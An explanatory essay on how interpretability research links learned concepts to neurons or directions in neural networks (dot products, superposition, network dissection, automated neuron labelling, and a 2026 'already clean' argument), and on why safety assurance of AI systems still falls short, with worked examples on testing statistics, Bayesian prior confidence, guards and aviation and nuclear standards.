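# Linking learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, and what safety assurance still lacks

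## What does it mean to link a concept to a group of neurons?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions. Training sets these numbers through an automatic process of trial and correction, so engineers can observe what a network does without knowing how it does it. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out how, and one of its main methods is to link concepts that people recognise, such as "dog" or "flattery", to activity inside the network.

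Safety engineers want such links because they could help with assurance, which means justifying a claim that a system will not cause certain harms, or will do so only very rarely (for instance, no more than once in a million uses). In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers understand most AI systems too poorly for this. In a footnote to the June 2025 revision, they acknowledge recent progress in associating learned concepts with "specific clusters of artificial neurons", but call it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". Whether they are right depends on what these associations are and how much each one establishes.

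### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and passes the total through a simple function. Researchers call the output the neuron's activation. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron might have two inputs, weights of 1 and −0.5, and no offset. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the neuron outputs 0.5. If the inputs are 1 and 3, the total is −0.5, and the neuron outputs 0.

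A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. For a given input, the activations of all the neurons in a layer, listed in a fixed order, form the layer's activation vector. A layer of four neurons produces a vector of four numbers, while layers in large models produce vectors of thousands.

A network that sorts photographs into categories takes the brightness of every pixel as input. Its last layer has one output per category, and the highest output is its answer. Before training, its weights are random, and so are its answers. Training uses a large set of correctly labelled photographs. For each batch, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts every weight in the direction that reduces it. Nobody assigns a neuron to look for ears or fur, but some recognisable structure tends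 to appear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early inspection of an image network in which the first layers responded to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns.

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is first converted into a list of numbers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another's. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Both parts of every layer add their results to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's list of numbers. The model uses the final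 total to compute a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

A simple image classifier produces one activation vector per layer for each photograph, while a language model produces one per layer for each token in a sentence. Researchers look for concepts in these vectors.

### Four things that "cluster" could mean

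In most of this research, a concept is a property of the input or task that a person can name. Researchers have considered several ways that neurons could represent concepts, including the one the word "cluster" suggests, in which each concept has its own small group of neurons.

The simplest case is a concept linked to a single neuron. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the activation of a neuron for "blue" would be large whenever the current token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing that activation would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection.

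A concept could also be represented by a small set of neurons acting together. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". Assigning meanings to pairs rather than single neurons lets a network represent more concepts, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 different pairs. But if a photograph shows a cat on a chair, all three neurons are active, so anyone decoding them will also find bread. A network can share neurons this way only if few concepts are present at once, or if it can tolerate the interference.

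A direction assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer. Each weight may be positive, negative or close to zero, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present. The name comes from geometry. An activation vector with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a list of a thousand weights picks out a direction in that space. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list several counterexamples.

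Some of those counterexamples involve curved or many-dimensional regions of the space. A direction might fail, for example, if a network places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A weighted sum that peaks at Monday will give Tuesday and Sunday the same value, because they are equally far from Monday. To tell all the days apart by their positions, a researcher would generally need two weighted sums, one for each axis, and would have to know about the circle.

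The footnote rests on one study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which searched for concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. "Cluster" is a loose description of what the study found, which was directions in the model's residual stream, where each entry is a running total to which many neurons have contributed. Most of these directions also had no close match among individual neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the directions sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the direction's activity, where 1 would be a perfect match. This result does not exclude small sets of neurons, but nothing in the definition of a direction limits it to a few neurons, so the study does not show that each concept has its own small group.

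### A worked example

Suppose that one layer of an image classifier has just four neurons, and that a researcher has found a direction for "dog" with these weights:

d = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5)

The negative weight means that activity in neuron 3 counts as evidence against a dog. Now the network processes a photograph of a dog facing the camera, and the layer produces this activation vector:

a = (2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 1.4)

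To measure how strongly "dog" is present, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this the dot product:

a · d = (2.0 × 0.5) + (1.0 × 0.5) + (0.4 × −0.5) + (1.4 × 0.5) = 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.7 = 2.0

The researcher also needs a threshold above which to count the concept as present. Here it is 1.5, so the photograph passes. The same calculation for three more photographs gives the following (all the numbers are invented):

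| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Dot product | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, facing the camera | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Dog, from behind | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Cat, facing the camera | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| Bus | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | No |

No single neuron can separate the two dogs from everything else, but the weighted sum does. Neuron 1 gives the same output for the cat as for the first dog, and almost nothing for the second dog. Neurons 2 and 4 each give the bus a higher value than one of the dogs. In neuron 3, a low value points to a dog, but the bus gets a lower value than the first dog. The two dogs reach similar totals from quite different neuron values, so a researcher who looked for one characteristic pattern of active neurons might miss what the two photographs have in common.

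Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. A threshold of 1.0 would count the bus as a dog, while 1.9 would miss the dog seen from behind. In real networks the scores for the two groups usually overlap, so no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

### Correlation, effect and completeness

If the researcher says that this direction "represents" dogs, the claim could be about correlation, effect or completeness. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

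The claim about correlation is that activity along the direction goes together with the concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls this coactivation. The table above is evidence of this kind, though four photographs are far too few. A proper check has to look for cases where the direction is active but no dog is present, and cases where a dog is present but the direction is inactive. The second kind is harder to count for abstract concepts, because the researcher needs a fair sample of everything that falls under the concept. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found this harder to measure. Researchers who rely on correlation can also give a direction the wrong name. Freiesleben mentions a familiar case in which a network may separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A direction in such a network could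 detect snow and still be active for nearly every wolf in the test set.

The claim about effect is that the network uses the direction to reach its answer. A direction could track dogs perfectly without affecting any later layer. It would then carry information about the photograph without helping to explain the network's answer. Freiesleben therefore adds a condition for representation, which he calls functional role. Removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's contribution to the prediction. For example, if part of a network represents addition, removing it should leave the network unable to solve sums it could solve before.

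Researchers test whether a direction affects the network's output by changing the activations. In the four-neuron example, the researcher can subtract 2.0 × d from the first dog's activation vector, which leaves (1.0, 0.0, 1.4, 0.4), a vector whose dot product with d is zero. The researcher then runs the later layers on the altered vector. If the output for "dog" falls, the direction matters to the answer, at least for this photograph. In the reverse experiment, the researcher adds 2.0 × d to the cat's vector, which raises its score from 0.6 to 2.6, and checks whether the network now answers "dog".

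Completeness is the much stronger claim that the direction, or a whole collection of directions, accounts for everything relevant that the network does. The subtraction above gives a rough sense of how far one direction can fall short. The squares of the first dog's four activations add up to 7.12. After the "dog" part is removed, the squares of what remains add up to 3.12. By this measure, 44% of the layer's activity for a photograph of a dog lies outside the "dog" direction. That activity might encode the lawn, the lighting or the breed, or it might be another route by which the network recognises dogs. Barez and colleagues treat completeness and causal validity as separate tests and measure them separately. They point out that although researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, this does not show that the direction is the only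 way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal.

Another obstacle to completeness is that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. Barez and colleagues define "concept" broadly enough to include these, as any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts. If such concepts exist and affect what a network does, a list of everything with a human name would omit them, however accurate its entries. Templeton and colleagues describe their own set of directions as incomplete and add that they lack rigorous ways to evaluate whether those directions faithfully capture the model's computations. Incompleteness matters a great deal for assurance, because a bound on how often a system fails must also cover failures that arise outside the explained part.

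## What must be known about a system before it can be assured?

The standard that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to AI predates today's neural networks and comes from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil, where one failure can kill many people. Engineers in these industries usually have to assure a system before it enters service.

### Hazards, faults and failures

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. For an autopilot, one hazard is that the aircraft pitches down when nobody has commanded it. Whether this causes an accident depends on the aircraft's height, the weather and the crew, so engineers look for hazards in the system and its surroundings together. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own.

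A failure occurs when a system does not behave as it should. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, such as a mistaken line of code, and an error is the incorrect internal state that connects the two. Suppose a programmer codes a rarely used altitude setting in the wrong unit. This fault may have no effect for years. When a pilot selects that setting, the computer stores the wrong altitude (an error) and the aircraft levels off too low (a failure).

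Faults in a neural network are harder to locate. Unwanted behaviour usually arises from many weights acting together, most of which also contribute to correct answers, so there may be no single defect for an engineer to find and repair.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Engineers justify a claim about a system in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. Safety cases became a legal requirement for British offshore operators after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Operators must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable (Stroud, 2026, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*).

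An assurance case consists of a claim about what the system will or will not do in a given setting, evidence such as test results, design analyses and inspection records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the operator of a driverless shuttle might claim that the shuttle will fail to brake for a person in its path no more than once in 10 million hours. The evidence might include a year of trials, and the argument might depend on the premise that conditions in the trials matched those on the route. If the trials all took place in daylight and the shuttle also runs at night, that premise is false and the case fails, even if the test results were good.

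The international standard that Stroud cites makes the same distinction in logical terms. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. An assurance case needs an argument that is also sound, meaning that its premises are true.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. The first, intent, is to show that the written requirements capture what people need from the system, including protection against its hazards. The second, correctness, is to show that the finished system meets those requirements. The third, innocuity, is to show that any part of the system not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

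In the shuttle example, a requirement to brake for "pedestrians" might fail on intent because it leaves out people in wheelchairs. A detector that misses pedestrians in the rain would fail on correctness. The software would fail on innocuity if it still contained a parking routine from an earlier product that could take over the brakes under some conditions.

Experience in aviation suggests that intent is the hardest of the three for conventional software. In their paper on where AI assurance might go wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify an implementation against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements and the hazard analysis behind them. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers of a flight-control function had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in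 a single sensor. Verification has succeeded with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis, and testing. These are slow and expensive, but they work because engineers can follow how the software operates.

Machine learning makes all three tasks harder. Training examples largely replace written requirements, so there is less to check against what the developers intended. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, finds that hazard analysis is very difficult because current AI applications generally lack specifications and their decision-making is opaque. Developers of a general-purpose model also do not know where other companies will deploy it, so they cannot list the hazards of each use.

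Showing correctness normally requires knowing how the implementation works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Showing innocuity may be the most demanding task. In conventional software, engineers can trace most of the code to a requirement and examine the rest. Nobody derived the individual weights of a trained network from a requirement, so in this sense engineers would have to examine the whole network.

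Evidence that a direction linked to the concept "pedestrian" drives the braking decision might support an argument for correctness. It would do little to establish innocuity, which requires an account of everything else in the network that could affect the brakes.

### How far can testing go?

If testing could show that the network fails rarely enough, nobody would need to know how it works. Whether testing can show this depends on how low the failure rate must be.

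Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. An engineer who observes 3/p trials without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p, because a system with a rate of p or higher would pass that many trials without a failure no more than about 5% of the time.

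| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Duration if a trial takes one second | Duration if a trial takes one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 125 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days | 342 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 342,000 years |

The bottom row is a real target in aviation. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is likely during the life of all aircraft of one type, which engineers commonly translate into a rate of one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a single aircraft would have to fly for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before one failure was expected. Even a thousand aircraft tested at once would need 342 years to reach 95% confidence. Simulators can run faster than real time, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches the world.

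The table also assumes that the trials resemble real use, with rare situations in the right proportions, that the engineer recognises every failure, and that the system stays the same. A subtly wrong medical summary is much harder to recognise than a collision. If the developer retrains the network, the count strictly starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed from about 3/p to about 4.7/p.

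### What does prior confidence add?

Aircraft software enters service without 342,000 years of tests because engineers combine testing with other evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this combination using conservative Bayesian inference. The analyst starts with a prior probability that the system contains no faults that could cause the failure in question, then updates it as evidence arrives. The method is conservative because the analyst makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

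A simple version works as follows. Let θ be the prior probability that the system is free of such faults, in which case it will pass every trial. With probability 1 − θ it has a fault, and the analyst does not know how often the fault causes failures. The most pessimistic assumption is that the failure rate is just above the limit p, because this breaks the claim while being as hard as possible to detect. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the system meets the claim is then at least:

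θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the number of trials needed to reach 95% confidence depends on θ:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults (θ) | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | No number is enough |
| 10% | About 5,140 |
| 50% | About 2,940 |
| 90% | About 750 |
| 95% | None |

Prior confidence of 90% cuts the testing by roughly three quarters. This is useful for a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but a target of one failure in a billion hours still requires about 750 million hours of tests. At such extreme rates, nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from θ.

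The method is more useful for judging how long the system will survive in service. Suppose θ is 90% and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another 10,000 hours under the same conditions is at least 92%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version. If faults caused frequent failures, the first 1,000 hours would probably have exposed them, and if they caused failures only very rarely, the next 10,000 hours would probably pass without one. The worst case is in between, at about one failure every 4,000 hours. An operator can use this result to start with a small deployment and extend it as failure-free experience accumulates. The guarantee depends on prior confidence, and without any, the guaranteed probability is zero.

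The value of θ cannot come from the same tests, because the analyst would be counting them twice. In conventional engineering it comes from the design, because reviewers can follow how the program meets each requirement and look for ways it might not. The good record of aircraft software gives some reason to trust this kind of review. That record is not a reason to trust a neural network, which is developed differently and which reviewers cannot inspect in the same way.

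Many networks are known to make errors. If an image classifier has mislabelled one photograph in a hundred, the probability that it is free of faults is zero. An engineer would need a narrower claim, such as that the network contains nothing that would cause one particular dangerous failure. To be 90% confident in that claim before testing, the engineer would need to know a good deal about what the network computes.

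### Levels of assurance, and two perspectives on AI

Some systems need less assurance than others. Bloomfield and Rushby sketch what they call a speculative scale of assurance levels, where weak assurance corresponds to a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and strong assurance to about 1 in a billion. The most extreme figure they consider is 1 in a trillion. The gaps between levels matter more than the exact boundaries, because a method that works at 1 in 1,000 must become a million times more discriminating to work at 1 in a billion, and more of the same testing will not achieve this.

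*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways of handling AI components. From the dependability perspective, developers and assessors must understand almost completely how a critical system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or reduces them. Nobody understands large neural networks this well, so engineers should treat the network as untrusted and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers can gain some assurance about the network itself through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions on its use.

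Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them, although their own work favours the dependability end. They are blunter in a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), where they call the alignment of opaque models intractable and urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI.

Better explanations of the network could gradually raise the level of assurance for someone who wants to assure it directly. An engineer at the dependability end would treat the network differently only if the explanation were nearly complete. A partial explanation could still help this engineer in other ways, such as by revealing a hazard that a guard should cover.

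### What do standards and guidance require?

Standards bodies have had to adapt methods that assume people write software from requirements. The most developed work is in aviation. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published concept papers on machine learning that give companies an early view of what it may later require. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* set out objectives for systems that assist people. According to the trade publication AIN (2024), a second issue in March 2024 extended the guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team.

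In the second issue, EASA divides its chapter on AI assurance into two parts. One, learning assurance, covers the data, the training process and the checks on the resulting model. The other, explainability, covers what engineers or investigators need during development and after operation to find out why a system behaved as it did. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, have also worked on a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning.

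For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and AI. Adelard included it in a March 2026 survey of current standards, but described regulation as a whole as still emerging. Before starting, an assessor may have to assume that a model stops learning before deployment. Adelard's report mostly considers such models, because assurance of a model that keeps learning would have to cover every way its behaviour might change. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases. A companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades AI systems in the nuclear industry by safety risk, so that those with minimal risk can come first.

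Some established methods offer little for AI, as British nuclear practice illustrates. Stroud describes a justification with two "legs" for systems that contain complex software. The manufacturer shows that it followed good practice, and then independent assessors use different techniques to build confidence in the product. For AI, Stroud questions what good practice would be and whether independent assessors can do more than test the system from the outside. He concludes that confidence in an AI system requires understanding it.

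Guidance from the University of York is more specific about what people should understand. It includes AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component in stages, from safety requirements and data to deployment. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, separate guidance from the same programme, lists what may need explaining, including a model's overall logic, individual decisions, and how the model's parameters and structures relate to concepts that people understand. Researchers attempt to explain this last relationship when they link concepts to neurons or directions.

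*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) turns such needs into a reusable argument, whose top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable for its intended context. To support this claim, a developer must show that the explanations use the right method, reach the right people at the right time and place, and come in a format those people can follow. The explanations must also match how the model really works. Ward and Habli warn that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs closely and still mislead, because it may miss causal relationships or change sharply after a small change in the input. They also distinguish explanations of single decisions from explanations of a whole model. Only the second kind supports reasoning about all possible future outcomes, which a bound on the failure rate requires.

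Ward and Habli's worked example shows how little can count as "sufficient". It is a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own procedure. Ward and Habli accept this as transparency at the level of the system, even though nobody interpreted either network. The map may well help a clinician catch a mistake in a particular patient's case. However, it doesn't show how often the first network produces a map that is plausible but wrong, so a claim about failure rates would need other evidence.

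### Is the demand too strict?

One objection is that society already accepts technologies that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades while its mechanism remained unclear, and regulators approve medicines mainly on the results of clinical trials. By the same reasoning, trials might be enough to assure a neural network.

The comparison with drugs is fair only for moderate failure rates. By the 3/p rule, a trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000. Rarer harms may be discovered only after approval, when many more people have taken the drug and some have been hurt. Patients and regulators can accept this when the drug treats a serious illness and each case of harm affects one person. The argument is much weaker when a single failure could kill hundreds. Scale matters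 too, since an AI service used a billion times a day would fail a million times daily at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Testing alone can therefore be adequate for failure rates down to about 1 in 1,000 uses, and perhaps 1 in 10,000, if the trials are realistic. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that statistical testing may suffice in some cases. At 1 in a million, testing alone could still be enough where trials are cheap, conditions are stable and a computer can reliably recognise failures. An automated factory inspection line might qualify, but a self-driving car probably would not. Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours.

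A better reply for these extreme rates is to leave the network unexplained and add a guard, a separate component that checks the network's output or overrides it when danger is near. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of automatic emergency braking, a simple sensor such as radar detects an obstacle, and a conventional control program applies the brakes. Engineers can strongly assure this system for a narrow situation, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

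Suppose that a driving network creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and that the guard fails in one such situation in a million. The combined rate is one accident in a billion hours, even though nobody has explained how the network works. But the one-in-a-million figure has to hold in the situations that the network gets wrong. If 1% of these occur in conditions that also defeat the guard's sensor, the combined rate is at least one accident in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times worse than the target. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the benefit of using different components is hard to estimate in any particular case. Simple guards may also brake needlessly, cause a rear-end collision, or do nothing about hazards outside the narrow situation they cover.

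Guards also shift the need for understanding to a simpler component. The guard in this example needs strong assurance too, which is feasible because people designed it and can analyse it. Guards work best for physical hazards that a simple measurement can detect, such as an obstacle ahead or excessive pressure in a reactor.

Relying on a simple guard works much less well for general-purpose language models. As Bloomfield and Rushby observe in their 2025 paper, correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for tasks such as research or correspondence. The guard will then often have to be another AI system, which also lacks a design that engineers can inspect. If such a language model could also cause catastrophic harm, its developers would have neither enough tests nor a simple guard to rely on. They would have to restrict its use or learn much more about how it works.

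## Can individual neurons be read as concepts?

The simplest link would be between one concept and one neuron. If most neurons had a single readable meaning, engineers could inspect a network piece by piece, somewhat like reviewing a program line by line. The first large tests, on image networks, were encouraging. Researchers then found neurons with several apparently unrelated meanings, and much of the field stopped treating single neurons as the unit to study. Since October 2026, researchers have been arguing about whether that was a mistake.

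### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues measured how closely single neurons match concepts that people have marked in photographs. They assembled about 63,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts the labels cover individual pixels, so a photograph of a dog on a lawn has some pixels marked "dog" and others "grass".

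The networks in the study were convolutional, meaning they applied each neuron's weights at many positions across the image. Each neuron therefore produced a grid of activations, a low-resolution map of where it responded. Bau and colleagues enlarged this map to the size of the photograph and took the pixels above a threshold as the neuron's active region. They set each neuron's threshold at the level its activation exceeded in only 0.5% of positions across all the images.

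They then compared the active region with the labelled region, using a score called intersection over union:

overlap score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

The score is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they never touch. Bau and colleagues added up both counts over the whole collection before dividing. Here is the calculation for one neuron, the concept "dog" and three photographs (the numbers are invented):

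| Photograph | Pixels labelled "dog" | Pixels in active region | Pixels in both | Pixels in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, facing the camera | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Dog, from behind | 2,500 | 500 | 400 | 2,600 |
| Cat, facing the camera | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Total | 5,500 | 3,400 | 1,900 | 7,000 |

The score is 1,900 / 7,000, or about 0.27. The neuron misses most of the second dog and responds to the cat, and both errors lower its score.

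Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, because when the neuron's most active region and the concept's region are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. That is still roughly 15 times the overlap expected by chance, so the match is meaningful, but more than nine-tenths of the neuron's strongest activity could lie outside the concept.

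The method also depends on its list of concepts. If a neuron responds to a shape that nobody labelled, the method will either find no match or name the neuron after an object that often has that shape.

### Are single neurons special?

Szegedy and colleagues (2013) had suggested that single neurons were not special, because random mixtures of neurons seemed just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which replaces each neuron's output with a weighted mixture of all the outputs in the layer. For two neurons with outputs a and b, one rotation gives the mixtures 0.71a + 0.71b and 0.71b − 0.71a. Rotation loses no information, because the two mixtures determine a and b.

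The mixtures matched far fewer labelled concepts than the original neurons did, and the number fell as the rotation increased. The two counts should have been about equal if concepts had no particular connection to neurons. A likely reason for the gap is that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron's total input separately, so the network treats neurons differently from other directions, and training can make use of this difference.

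The experiment shows that individual neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do, but not whether carefully chosen mixtures would match them better still. A neuron that matches one concept may also respond to others.

### Neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes the best-known example of a neuron with several meanings. The neuron is in a late layer of InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014, and it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Network Dissection could have labelled it "cat" or "car", but either label would have been incomplete.

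Polysemantic neurons like this one are hard to use as evidence. An engineer who sees the neuron active cannot tell whether the network has found a cat or a car. An engineer who has looked at only a few examples, all of them cats, will not expect the neuron to respond to cars too.

*Zoom In* also offered a possible explanation. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars, apparently by detecting windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car information seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that a network short of neurons can store a concept across neurons that already have other uses, provided the concepts rarely appear together.

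Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that very small networks can store more concepts than they have neurons. In one experiment, a network had to compress five numbers, each representing the strength of one concept, into two neurons and then rebuild all five. When the concepts were often present together, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was rare, it stored all five, spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon.

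### Three concepts in two neurons

A smaller example shows where the interference comes from. Suppose two neurons, whose outputs may be negative, store three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart:

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction, then replaces negative results with zero.

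| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Dog" reading | "Car" reading | "Tree" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog, car and tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, the reading is perfect. When two are present, each reads at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out and the layer looks the same as when none is present. Neither neuron has a single meaning, because each changes with at least two concepts.

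Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, an input containing a dog also contains at least one of the other concepts only about 2% of the time. If each appears in half of all inputs, this rises to 75%, and the readings are usually wrong.

Packing more concepts into the same neurons can also produce false readings, like the bread in the three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten. Suppose two neurons store five concepts in a regular pentagon. When two non-neighbouring concepts are present, their vectors add up to one that points at the concept between them. That absent concept gets a reading of 0.62, and the two present concepts get 0.19 each.

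If large networks work like this, researchers need to start by recovering the underlying directions, not by listing what each neuron responds to. For this reason, many turned to sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to find such directions.

### Using a language model to label neurons

Before much of the field turned to other approaches, a team at OpenAI tried to label every neuron in a language model automatically (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, 2023). The team used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much less capable model from 2019.

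The method has three steps. To explain a neuron, GPT-4 receives passages that activate it strongly, along with each token's activation, and writes a short description such as "references to Canada". To simulate the neuron, GPT-4 receives the description and new passages without activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. To score the description, the researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activations scores about 0.

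If a neuron has a second meaning, a description that covers only the first gets a lower score, even if it describes the first perfectly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 for "Toronto", 8 for "cello" and 0 for four other words. A simulation based on the description "references to Canada" predicts 8 for "Toronto" and 0 for everything else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.63.

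Bills and colleagues found that 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7 when the test passages included some that activated the neuron strongly. A correlation of 0.7 means the simulation accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity. When all the test passages were random, only 732 neurons scored that high.

Human raters did no better with another small model. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that when Anthropic researchers studied a one-layer language model in 2023, its median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

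Scores may be low because the neurons lack a simple meaning or because the explainer failed to find it. GPT-4 saw only a few passages for each neuron and could not run follow-up experiments. Most researchers took the results as further evidence that neurons were hard to read, which was reasonable at the time, but the study could not separate these two causes.

### "Already clean"

Cammarata had worked on both *Zoom In* and the OpenAI labelling project. On 15 October 2026, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, he published what he calls an informal essay, arguing that he and others had misread the evidence. He offers as a working hypothesis that neurons and their connections are already the readable parts of a network, so researchers can study them directly instead of first training another model to untangle them.

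He begins with the cat-and-car neuron. When he looked again at the images that activate it, he noticed that cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. The V shape explains more than "cats and cars" does because it also predicts responses to other objects.

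Cammarata also withdraws *Zoom In*'s claim about the car circuit. If the network had stored "car" across a set of dog neurons, some later part of the network would have to read that combination back out, and he reports that nothing does. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

Cammarata's most direct test was to retrain InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable in the retrained network, which has newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smaller networks had broader meanings, rather than mixing more unrelated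 concepts as superposition would predict. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

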